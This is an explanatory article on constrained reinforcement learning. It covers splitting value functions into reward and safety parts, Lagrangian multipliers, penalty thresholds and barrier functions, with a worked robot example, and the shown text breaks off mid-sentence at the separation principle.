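# Splitting value functions into reward and safety parts in constrained reinforcement learning

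## Rewards, constraints and the value functions that measure them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent has to respect. For example, a warehouse robot should deliver quickly without running into people. Most such agents choose their actions using value functions, which estimate what a choice leads to in the long run. With a constraint, the agent has to estimate both the future reward and whether safe behaviour will still be possible after the choice. Methods differ in how they divide the value function between these two estimates and in how they recombine the parts, which is difficult because the parts cannot always simply be added together.

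### States, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, written $\pi$, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

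An agent that follows a policy produces a run, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The discounted return of the run is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Chance affects the run, so values are averages over runs. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ from then on.

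Any return is the first reward plus the discounted return from the next state onwards. Values therefore obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that $\pi$ picks there. The best achievable values, $Q^*$, obey a similar equation with the best next action in place of the policy's own:

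$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that has $Q^*$ needs no further planning, since the action with the highest value in each state is optimal.

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates $Q^*$ from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. After every step, it moves the entry for the action it took slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimates converge if the agent updates every entry infinitely often and the size of the updates shrinks at a suitable rate, standard conditions that Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues restate in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table, and a learned estimate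 of this kind is usually called a critic.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. It first chooses "long", which ends the run with a reward of 6 and no damage, or "short", which gives no immediate reward and leads to a narrow passage. There it chooses "fast", which ends the run with a reward of 10 and a damage probability of 0.1, or "slow", which ends it with a reward of 8 and a damage probability of 0.02. The robot collects the reward whether or not damage occurs, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). It has three policies, not counting random mixtures.

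| Policy | Expected reward | Probability of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 0 |
| Short, then slow | 8 | 0.02 |
| Short, then fast | 10 | 0.1 |

The Bellman equation gives the optimal reward values, working backwards from the end. The passage is worth 10 because the robot can choose "fast" there, so at the start "short" is worth 10 and "long" is worth 6. A robot that learns from reward alone takes the short route at full speed and does damage in one run out of ten.

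### What a constraint permits in a single run

A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward. Cost is never negative, and total cost has a value function, $V_c^\pi$, with the same kind of definition and Bellman equation as the value function for reward. For the robot, the cost is a damage signal, which is 1 when a transition does damage and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways of turning costs or unsafe states into a constraint. Readers need only three kinds of limit to follow the disputes about splitting value functions.

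The most popular kind of constraint limits the expected total cost from the start, $V_c^\pi \le \xi$, for some threshold $\xi$. If the robot's threshold is 0.02, "short, then slow" is the best policy that meets the constraint. One run in fifty still ends in damage, which is allowed because the limit applies only to the average. If a run can contain several violations, the average also doesn't show how they are spread across runs. An expected total of 0.1 could mean one violation in every tenth run or ten violations in every hundredth run.

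Limiting the probability that anything goes wrong during a run is different from limiting the expected cost, although *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a suitable choice of cost can make an expected-cost limit imply a limit on this probability. The two limits are the same if the run ends at the first damage, as in *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), because total damage is then either 0 or 1 and its expected value is the probability of damage. The robot's task has this form, so the last column of the table gives both the expected damage and the probability of damage.

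An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the threshold with probability one. *Saute RL* (2022) defines a constrained MDP with this type of constraint. A low-cost run therefore can't offset a high-cost one, but with a threshold of three collisions, every run may still contain three. If the threshold is zero, the robot can only choose "long", because a damage probability of 0.02 is too high, and its reward drops from 8 to 6. According to Wachi and colleagues, stricter constraints bring more safety and usually less reward.

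The third kind is a limit that holds at every state. A constraint function $h$ gives each state a number, for instance the required clearance from obstacles minus the actual clearance, and a value above zero marks a violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the ordinary discounted return subject to $h(x_t) \le 0$ at all times $t$. A wide margin early in the run cannot offset a later violation, but the robot may travel right at the limit indefinitely because the values of $h$ are not summed over time. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) also starts from the demand for full compliance at each time step, but its method aims at compliance in expectation, which again allows single runs to break the limit.

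When the damage signal is 0 or 1 and the budget is zero, the almost-sure limit on total damage and the limit on damage at every step both rule out any damage. Wachi and colleagues show that, with a larger budget, the agent can convert the limit on the total into a limit on every step by tracking how much of the budget remains. The damage at each step must then not exceed that remainder.

Constraints also differ in when they start to apply. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the constraint to hold almost surely even while the agent is still learning. Its motivating cases are planetary exploration and healthcare. Algorithms that constrain expected total cost are usually designed to meet their limit only once training has converged.

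### Harmless now and already lost

An agent can satisfy a limit at this step and have no way of satisfying it later. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car that follows another one much too fast. The distance is still safe and the car will not collide at the next step, but because its braking power is limited, it will reach a point where every action ends in a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second each second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so if a stationary obstacle is 30 metres ahead, no policy can prevent the collision, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

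A state $x_t$ is feasible if some policy $\pi$ can satisfy the constraint forever from there, with $h(x_{t+i}) \le 0$ for every $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$. The feasible region is the set of all such states. In the braking example, it contains the combinations of speed $v$ and distance $d$ with $v^2/(2b) \le d$, where $b$ is the maximum deceleration. The set of states that satisfy the constraint now is larger, and includes the state of the car 30 metres from the obstacle, which is outside the feasible region.

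A state is feasible if some policy could stay safe from it. The region from which a given policy actually stays safe can be much smaller. For example, a badly trained driver crashes from places where a good one would have stopped. Yang and colleagues describe how this region starts small for a typical learned policy, because its first actions are close to random, and expands with training. They also show that planning a few steps ahead may not be enough. In their braking task, a controller that plans only five steps ahead keeps driving too fast, and by the time it brakes as hard as it can, it can no longer avoid violating the constraint.

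Their definitions assume deterministic transitions. Where transitions are random, "keeps the constraint" has to mean with probability one. By that standard the robot's narrow passage is infeasible, because both ways out carry a risk, even though standing in it does no harm. The start is feasible because "long" is available there. A robot under an almost-sure constraint therefore has to recognise the danger one step before any action can do damage. It needs a value function to do this, since the damage signal for "short" is zero.

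### Where the parts add up and where they do not

For one fixed policy, splitting the value is harmless. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the corresponding theorem for any weighted sum of reward signals. If damage carries a price $\lambda$, the theorem gives

$$Q^\pi_{r-\lambda d}(s,a) = Q^\pi_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q^\pi_d(s,a)$$

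where $r$ is reward and $d$ is damage. Both parts must use the same discount factor and, above all, the same policy. For "short, then slow" at a price of 150, the value is 8 − 150 × 0.02 = 5, whether the robot learns the combined signal or learns the two parts and subtracts.

The optimal values do not behave this way. At the start, the best reward value is 10 and the least damage is 0. Both values are correct, but no single policy attains both. A reward of 10 requires choosing "short" and then "fast", while zero damage requires choosing "long". Randomizing between these choices does not help, because any chance of entering the passage adds expected damage and any chance of staying out of it lowers the expected reward.

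An agent that combines the separately optimised parts anyway can choose the wrong action. With the penalty weight still at 150, the best reward after "short" is 10 and the least damage is 0.02, so the combined value of "short" is 10 − 3 = 7, which is higher than the 6 for "long". No policy achieves 7, because "fast" is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and "slow" is worth 8 − 3 = 5. The robot therefore enters the passage, where it can get at most 5, and gives up a sure 6. Any penalty weight between 100 and 200 leads to the same mistake.

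Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to the Bellman equation. Learning the parts separately replaces the maximum of a sum with a sum of maxima, which is never smaller, so the result is too high wherever the best next action differs between the parts. In their simplest example, an agent can collect one of two prizes, either of which ends the run, or stay put for no reward. If each prize is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value of staying is 0.9 under each part, because that part's prize will still be available at the next step. The two values add up to 1.8, compared with 1 for taking a prize, so the agent never moves.

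Juozapaitis and colleagues observed much the same behaviour in a small grid world. Their agent, which optimised each part of its value function separately, stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the run ended. Its estimate for gold included gold it could still fetch later, and its estimate for treasure included the treasure, but stepping up would have ended the run with the treasure alone. The same method had done well in two earlier test domains, so the error does not always ruin a policy. As they note, however, it can make a policy arbitrarily bad, and unlimited training does not correct it.

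*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) is an early statement of the problem. Several subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process, send action values to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The system behaves suboptimally if the subagents use Q-learning, but reaches an optimal policy if they use Sarsa, a related method that updates on the next action the agent actually takes. This is because Sarsa subagents all evaluate the arbitrator's policy, so their values add up to that policy's total value.

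Juozapaitis and colleagues obtain a similar result with a form of Q-learning. Their algorithm finds the next action with the highest total value and uses that action to update every part. They prove that, when the values are stored in a table, each part converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. With a penalty of 150, the algorithm would evaluate both parts of the robot's value function for "slow" in the passage, the value of "short" would be 5, and the robot would take the long route.

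The drawback of this repair for safety is that the damage estimate now describes what the shared policy would do, so it changes whenever the reward or the weight on damage does. The damage value of "short" is 0.1 if the robot goes on to maximise reward and 0.02 if it is as careful as it can be. The reward of 10 has to be paired with 0.1 because both assume the robot maximises reward, but only 0.02 measures how safe the robot could still be. A method that estimates safety independently of reward needs another way to combine the two.

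The approaches to this problem fall into six groups. Lagrangian methods train one shared policy on a weighted sum of reward and cost, and adjust the weight on cost, the Lagrange multiplier, until the limit holds. Barrier methods learn from the damage signal alone which actions can still be safe, and give all others a value of minus infinity. A third group, for problems where some damage is tolerable, includes the number of violations the agent has left in its state. A fourth learns the reward and safety parts together, pursuing reward inside the region currently estimated to be feasible and reducing violations outside it. A fifth replaces the sum over a run with a maximum or minimum, so that the value reflects the run's worst or best moment instead of its total. Shields let the learner pursue reward and use an outside component to block or replace unsafe actions.

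## Pricing violations: Lagrange multipliers and fixed penalties

According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), Lagrangian methods, which penalise cost with a weight, dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns without a model of its environment. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), they were the strongest group on safety. Their main advantage is that the agent still faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For a single policy, the reward and safety parts of the value function add up exactly, so any standard algorithm can maximise the weighted sum. The designer can also state a limit and let the algorithm find the weight. This is often much simpler than choosing the weight by hand, because, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) points out, the weight on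 a signal has no straightforward relation to the value that the trained policy ends up with.

### From a limit to a price

For a limit $V_c^\pi \le \xi$ on expected total cost, the Lagrangian value of a policy is its reward value minus the multiplier times its cost value, plus the multiplier times the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda V_c^\pi + \lambda\xi, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The last two terms subtract $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, increasing $\lambda$ lowers its Lagrangian value without bound. If it stays within the limit, its lowest Lagrangian value is its reward value, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The policy with the highest minimum over $\lambda$ therefore solves the constrained problem.

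The dual problem reverses the order by first finding the policy with the highest Lagrangian value for a fixed $\lambda$, $d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$, and then finding the $\lambda$ that minimizes $d(\lambda)$. Since $\lambda\xi$ is the same for every policy, the inner step is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. $d(\lambda)$ is never below the best return within the limit. It is also convex in $\lambda$, because it is a maximum of straight lines, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

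Suppose the warehouse robot may do at most 0.05 expected damage per run. Its best policy depends on the multiplier as follows.

| Multiplier | Best policy | $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | Short, then fast | $10 - 0.05\lambda$ |
| 25 to 100 | Short, then slow | $8 + 0.03\lambda$ |
| Above 100 | Long | $6 + 0.05\lambda$ |

The smallest value of $d$ is 8.75, at a multiplier of 25. With this multiplier, "fast" is worth 10 − 25 × 0.1 = 7.5 and "slow" is worth 8 − 25 × 0.02 = 7.5. The term $\lambda\xi$ adds 1.25 to each.

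The robot can earn a return of 8.75 within the limit. If it takes the short route and then chooses "fast" with probability $\theta$, its expected damage is $0.1\theta + 0.02(1-\theta)$, which equals the limit of 0.05 when $\theta = 0.375$. Its expected return is then 8 + 2 × 0.375 = 8.75. If the robot may not randomize, its best choice is "slow", with a return of 8.

### Why the dual problem gives the right return

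The agreement between the two figures of 8.75 holds far beyond this example. The standard reference for the theory is Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) cites it for the result that linear programming solves a constrained MDP when the model is known. Linear programming maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints on other weighted sums of those variables.

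The variables here are not the policy's probabilities. They are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, known together as the occupation measure. Both the return, $\sum r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, and the total cost, $\sum c(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, are weighted sums of these numbers. The only other requirements are that no $x(s,a)$ is negative and that visits balance. The agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there:

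$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \rho_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$$

Here $\rho_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$ and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state recovers the policy.

The variables in the robot's programme are how often it takes "long", "slow" and "fast", which add up to 1. The programme maximises $6x_{\text{long}} + 8x_{\text{slow}} + 10x_{\text{fast}}$ subject to $0.02x_{\text{slow}} + 0.1x_{\text{fast}} \le 0.05$, and the solution is 0, 0.625 and 0.375. The multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 raises the best return from 8.75 to 9. That is 0.25 more return for 0.01 more damage, so the multiplier is 25.

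Paternain and colleagues prove the corresponding result for continuous states and actions. The usual theorems on convex optimisation do not apply directly, because the value of a policy is not a concave function of its action probabilities. They instead study how the best return changes with the limit. If one policy is best for a strict limit and another for a loose one, some third policy has an occupation measure halfway between theirs, so its reward and cost are the averages of theirs. The curve of best return against limit therefore never bends upwards. For the robot, it climbs from 6 at zero damage to 8 at 0.02, with slope 100, and then to 10 at 0.1, with slope 25. This shape, together with one further condition, implies that the dual problem has the same value as the original, which is called a zero duality gap.

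The theorem also requires Slater's condition, which says that some policy must keep its cost strictly below the limit. This fails when the limit is zero, because cost is never negative. The theorem also assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that the agent can choose any probability distribution over actions.

Neural networks can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the nearest representable policy may be from the desired one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this ratio is $100\epsilon$. They also acknowledge that commonly used networks, which output only the mean and sometimes the variance of an action, are generally too restricted for the theorem. In their grid-world test, where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, the gap effectively vanished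 when they computed the best policy for each multiplier exactly. The gap grew when they forced the agent to treat blocks of cells alike, and with the coarsest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

Strong duality can fail when the agent is uncertain about the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which the agent knows the transition probabilities only within a range and has to plan for the worst of them. The duality gap is positive in this case and disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. The worst case can differ from one policy to another, so the value of a mixture of two policies may not be the average of their values.

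### The primal-dual loop

A learning agent has no list of transition probabilities to put into a linear programme. It instead alternates between improving the policy (the "primal" variable) and moving the multiplier (the "dual" one). A typical version with critics repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy $\pi$ and records the reward $r$ and cost $c$ of every step.
2. It fits two critics to these data. The reward critic $Q_r(s,a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma Q_r(s',a')$ and the cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$ towards $c + \gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in the next state.
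3. It changes the policy so that actions with a high weighted difference, $Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)$, become more likely.
4. It compares its estimated total cost $\hat V_c$ with the limit and sets $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat V_c - \xi))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Both critics in step 2 evaluate the same policy, so the loop doesn't add up values that no single policy attains together. Keeping the critics separate also lets the agent reweight them immediately when the multiplier changes, whereas a single critic for the combined signal would have to learn the new sum.

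Paternain and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multiplier before updating the multiplier. That can take too much computation, so most algorithms update both in parallel, changing the policy faster than the multiplier. Chow and colleagues object that the method gives little assurance about the agent's policies during training. While the multiplier is too low, the agent violates the safety constraint, and the algorithm raises the multiplier only in response to those violations.

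### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

A second difficulty remains even after the multiplier has reached its correct value. With a multiplier of exactly 25, "fast", "slow" and every mixture of the two have the same weighted value, 7.5, so the robot has no reason to choose "fast" with probability 0.375 rather than 0 or 1. Always choosing "fast" does twice the permitted damage, and always choosing "slow" earns 0.75 less return than the 0.375 mixture.

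*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties are common. An unconstrained MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the optimal policies of a constrained MDP often all randomise. If the best constrained policy mixes two actions, the right multiplier must make them equally good, because otherwise the mixture would not maximise the weighted sum. The right multiplier therefore identifies a set of policies that includes the right one and many wrong ones.

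In their example, an agent moves between a central region and two outer regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each outer one. The best policy picks each permitted move with probability one half. But if both multipliers are below 1, the agent maximises its weighted reward by spending half its time in the centre. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, it stays in the corresponding outer region forever. When both equal 1, every policy earns the same weighted reward, so the multipliers don't determine which one to follow.

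The loop therefore keeps switching. Suppose the robot finds the best policy for each multiplier, measures damage without error and uses a step size of 80. A round of "fast" raises the multiplier by 80 × 0.05 = 4, and a round of "slow" lowers it by 80 × 0.03 = 2.4. Starting from zero, the robot drives fast for seven rounds, which brings the multiplier to 28. It then repeats a cycle of three fast rounds and five slow ones, while the multiplier moves between 23.2 and 28.8. Over the cycle, damage averages 0.05 and return averages 8.75, which are exactly the right values. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that is either too dangerous or too cautious. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 25 but doesn't end the switching.

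One option is for the robot to reproduce the average by storing its policies and drawing one at random before each run, so that it drives fast in three runs out of eight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that this is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of several networks does not average their policies, and storing the whole sequence of networks is impractical.

Their alternative is to treat the multiplier as part of the state. During training, the agent sees many multipliers and learns a good policy for each. After training, the multiplier keeps updating and the agent acts on its current value. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements, and the switches become part of the solution. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet the constraints with probability one and that the expected reward is within $\eta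 B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the per-step deviation from the requirement. They assume that some policy meets every requirement by a margin and that the agent has unbiased estimates and a best policy for each multiplier.

The policy also switches faster this way. In the paper's run of an ordinary primal-dual method on the three-region task, the multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only at about 390,000 because it had to be relearned. However, the guarantee covers only averages over time, so a robot that drives fast today because it was careful yesterday still has a damage probability of 0.1 today.

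Results on last-iterate convergence address the final policy itself. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove that two modified algorithms approach an optimal constrained policy without any averaging. One of them adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and a quadratic term for the multiplier. The robot shows how the entropy bonus breaks the tie. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the best odds of "fast" against "slow" are

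$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \exp\left(\frac{2 - 0.08\lambda}{\tau}\right)$$

so each multiplier now has exactly one best probability, which changes smoothly with the price. For $\tau = 0.1$, a multiplier of about 25.6 gives 0.375. The bonus also distorts the objective, so in larger problems the weight has to be small for the policy to be nearly optimal.

Another way to break the tie is to penalize only the cost above the limit. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts $\sigma \max(0, V_c - \xi)$ and shows that the optimum is unchanged as long as $\sigma$ is at least the optimal multiplier. For the robot, any $\sigma$ above 25 makes 0.375 the single best probability, since the first 0.05 of damage carries no penalty and the penalty on any further damage exceeds the reward gained. The drawback is that the penalty depends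 on the expected total cost, so the agent cannot divide it among the steps as an ordinary reward with its own Bellman equation. The paper replaces the exact problem with a sequence of local approximations, each of which keeps the new policy close to the last.

### Steadier multipliers

Much of the practical work leaves the objective unchanged and improves step 4 of the loop. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) applies control engineering, where the usual update counts as integral control because the multiplier is a running sum of past violations. This sum reacts late, so it keeps growing while cost is already falling and stays high after the violation has ended. The paper adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds to the change in cost, and together they damp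 the oscillation.

A better controller cannot remove the tie by itself. If the robot fully re-optimises its policy in every round, it still chooses pure "fast" or pure "slow" at every multiplier other than 25. Damping helps when the policy changes gradually, because the probability of "fast" can then settle at an intermediate value. The evidence on how much it helps is mixed. In the tests of *Saute RL*, PID control did not differ significantly from the plain update, even after considerable tuning. On one car-driving task, PID control had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64).

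In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured return and cost over a range of fixed multipliers and found the results highly sensitive to the choice. Automatic updates matched and sometimes beat the best fixed value, but they oscillated. PID control reduced the oscillation but needed careful tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an observer that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The plain and PID updates are special cases of this method. Its reported reductions in oscillation come only from simulation.

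*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the multiplier's objective. For a fixed policy, $L$ is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact minimiser is zero if the mean cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value if it is above. This happens even when the cost estimate is perfect. The paper proposes replacing the linear objective with a curved one that also accounts for how much cost varies between runs. The multiplier then responds smoothly and can start to rise before the mean cost reaches the limit.

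The right scale for the multiplier also varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. The agent kept more than 75% of its unconstrained return with multipliers up to 1 in a simple grid navigation task, 10 in two of the simulated robot tasks and 30 in the other two. With an automatic update, the designer doesn't have to choose the multiplier, but the update's step size and upper bound still have to suit the task.

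### Reward and cost models for a language model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian split to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model with a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Annotators who give a single ranking have to trade off helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues had them judge the two separately, trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements, and adjusted a multiplier during fine-tuning. After three rounds of fine-tuning Alpaca-7B, a small open model, human evaluators found its answers more helpful and less harmful.

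Later papers remove the alternating updates or change the constraint. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which acts much like the entropy bonus in the robot's case and leaves one best policy for each multiplier. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to write the dual function in closed form, then computes the multiplier before fine-tuning the model once. A limit on average cost can let overcautious answers to some prompts make up for harmful answers to others, so *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) penalises violations prompt by prompt.

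### When a fixed penalty is enough

If no damage is acceptable, it may be unnecessary to adjust a multiplier or split the value function. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that with any penalty for failure above some finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and also optimal for the constrained task. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that an agent fails within time $T$ of leaving the feasible region.

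The argument compares the two sides of the region's boundary. Outside it, failure comes within $T$ steps, so with penalty $p$ and highest available reward $R$ the value of any infeasible state is at most

$$R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T}$$

The designer can push this as low as necessary by raising $p$. Values inside the region have a lower bound that does not depend on $p$, since a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough, every action that leaves the region is worse than every action that stays, and raising it further does not affect the choice among safe policies. With a high enough penalty, the designer can also recover the feasible region from the value function alone, as the set of states whose value exceeds a cut-off.

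The smaller the factor $\gamma^T$, the larger the required penalty. If the braking car from the previous section never exceeds 20 metres per second, it can delay an unavoidable collision by at most four seconds, or 40 steps of a tenth of a second. A penalty 40 steps away keeps 67% of its size when $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 1.5% when $\gamma = 0.9$, so the designer has to set a much larger penalty in the second case.

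Massiani and colleagues also explain why their result does not extend to a positive limit on risk. They construct a tie like the robot's, in which an agent should take a risky action with probability 0.1, but the only penalty compatible with that policy makes every other probability equally good. A zero duality gap guarantees that at least one solution of the penalized problem solves the constrained problem, not that all of them do. They therefore consider penalties alone ill-suited to tasks that permit some risk. When the limit is zero, the agent does not have to balance safe and unsafe actions, so a penalty above the threshold is sufficient.

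Random transitions change how large the penalty must be. "Slow" earns 2 more units of reward than "long" but does damage in one run in fifty, so the robot prefers "long" only if the penalty exceeds 2 / 0.02 = 100. "Fast" is more dangerous, but a penalty above 40 is enough to deter it, because it earns 4 extra units and does damage with probability 0.1. The least risky action that earns extra reward therefore sets the penalty. If "slow" did damage once in 5,000 runs, the threshold would be 10,000, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The threshold cannot grow this way in Massiani and colleagues' deterministic setting, because leaving the feasible region always leads to failure.

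Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a penalty that takes this into account, for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. It replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state and has size

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

whenever this is at least as severe as the lowest ordinary reward. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run from any state, under any policy that is sure to finish. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending, for the pair of policies where it matters least. The less the agent's actions change the risk, the larger the penalty has to be. Any penalty beyond this size makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards within the given range.

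For the robot, $D$ is 2 steps, $C$ is 0.02 and rewards lie between 0 and 10, so the penalty is 1,000. This is ten times the penalty required for its actual task, because the formula also has to cover a task in which both steps of the short route earn 10 and the long route earns nothing.

Computing $D$ and $C$ requires knowing about every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues had the agent estimate the penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values it had seen, which amounts to setting $C$ to 1. In a grid world with lava, the estimate grew as they made the agent's moves more random. Smaller penalties led to unsafe policies, and larger ones slowed learning. On a simulated navigation task that ended at any collision, their agent failed far less often than a Lagrangian baseline with a cost limit of zero, but earned somewhat less return. They describe its policies as very risk-averse.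 The method covers only unsafe states that end the run.

This slower learning limits, in practice, the claim that larger penalties do no harm. Massiani and colleagues make that claim about exact value functions, and they warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. At the threshold penalty of 100, the return of "slow" has a standard deviation of about 14 from run to run, while "slow" and "long" differ in reward by only 2. Rarer damage makes learning harder still. If damage occurs once in 5,000 runs and the penalty is 10,000, the standard deviation is about 141, and most runs contain no sign that "slow" is dangerous.

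## Learning safety first: a barrier function that ignores reward

When no damage is acceptable, a fixed penalty has to be larger the rarer the damage is. An infinite penalty is always large enough, because even the smallest chance of damage then outweighs any reward. It also lets the agent learn about safety separately from reward, because the agent can rule out an action after a single instance of damage, without knowing how likely the damage was or how much reward the action earns.

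Castellano and colleagues introduced this approach in *Assured RL*. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) added a proof that the agent can find every unsafe action in a finite expected number of trials. Both papers assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent receives a damage signal in addition to the reward.

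### Damage worth minus infinity

The method adds $\log(1-d_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $d_t$ is the damage signal. This term is 0 after a harmless transition, since $\log 1 = 0$, and minus infinity after damage. The constrained value of a policy is then

$$\bar V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \log(1-d_0) + \gamma r_1 + \log(1-d_1) + \gamma^2 r_2 + \log(1-d_2) + \dots\right]$$

The damage term has no discount factor. A discount would make no difference, because any positive fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity.

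If damage has an infinite penalty but zero probability, its expected penalty is zero times infinity, which is undefined. In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues therefore define the constrained value as the limit of a penalised value as the penalty $\lambda$ grows to infinity. For the warehouse robot, "short, then slow" is worth $8 - 0.02\lambda$ and "short, then fast" is worth $10 - 0.1\lambda$, so both fall to minus infinity. "Long" is worth 6 at every penalty, so its limit is 6.

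Maximising the constrained value solves the problem with a damage limit of zero. Every policy that risks damage has a value of minus infinity, while a policy that never does damage keeps its ordinary return. If a safe policy exists, the maximum is therefore the highest return of any safe policy.

### The separation principle

The damage terms on their own define two further value functions, one for states and one for state-action pairs:

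$$H^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log(1-d_0) + \log(1-d_1) + \dots\right], \qquad B^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log(1-d_0) + \log(1-d_1) + \dots \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The hard barrier functions here take only the values 0 and minus infinity. They differ from the control barrier functions used in control engineering, which are real-valued and keep a system inside a safe set through a limit on how fast their value may decrease.

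The separation principle states that, for every policy, the constrained value is the ordinary reward value plus the barrier:

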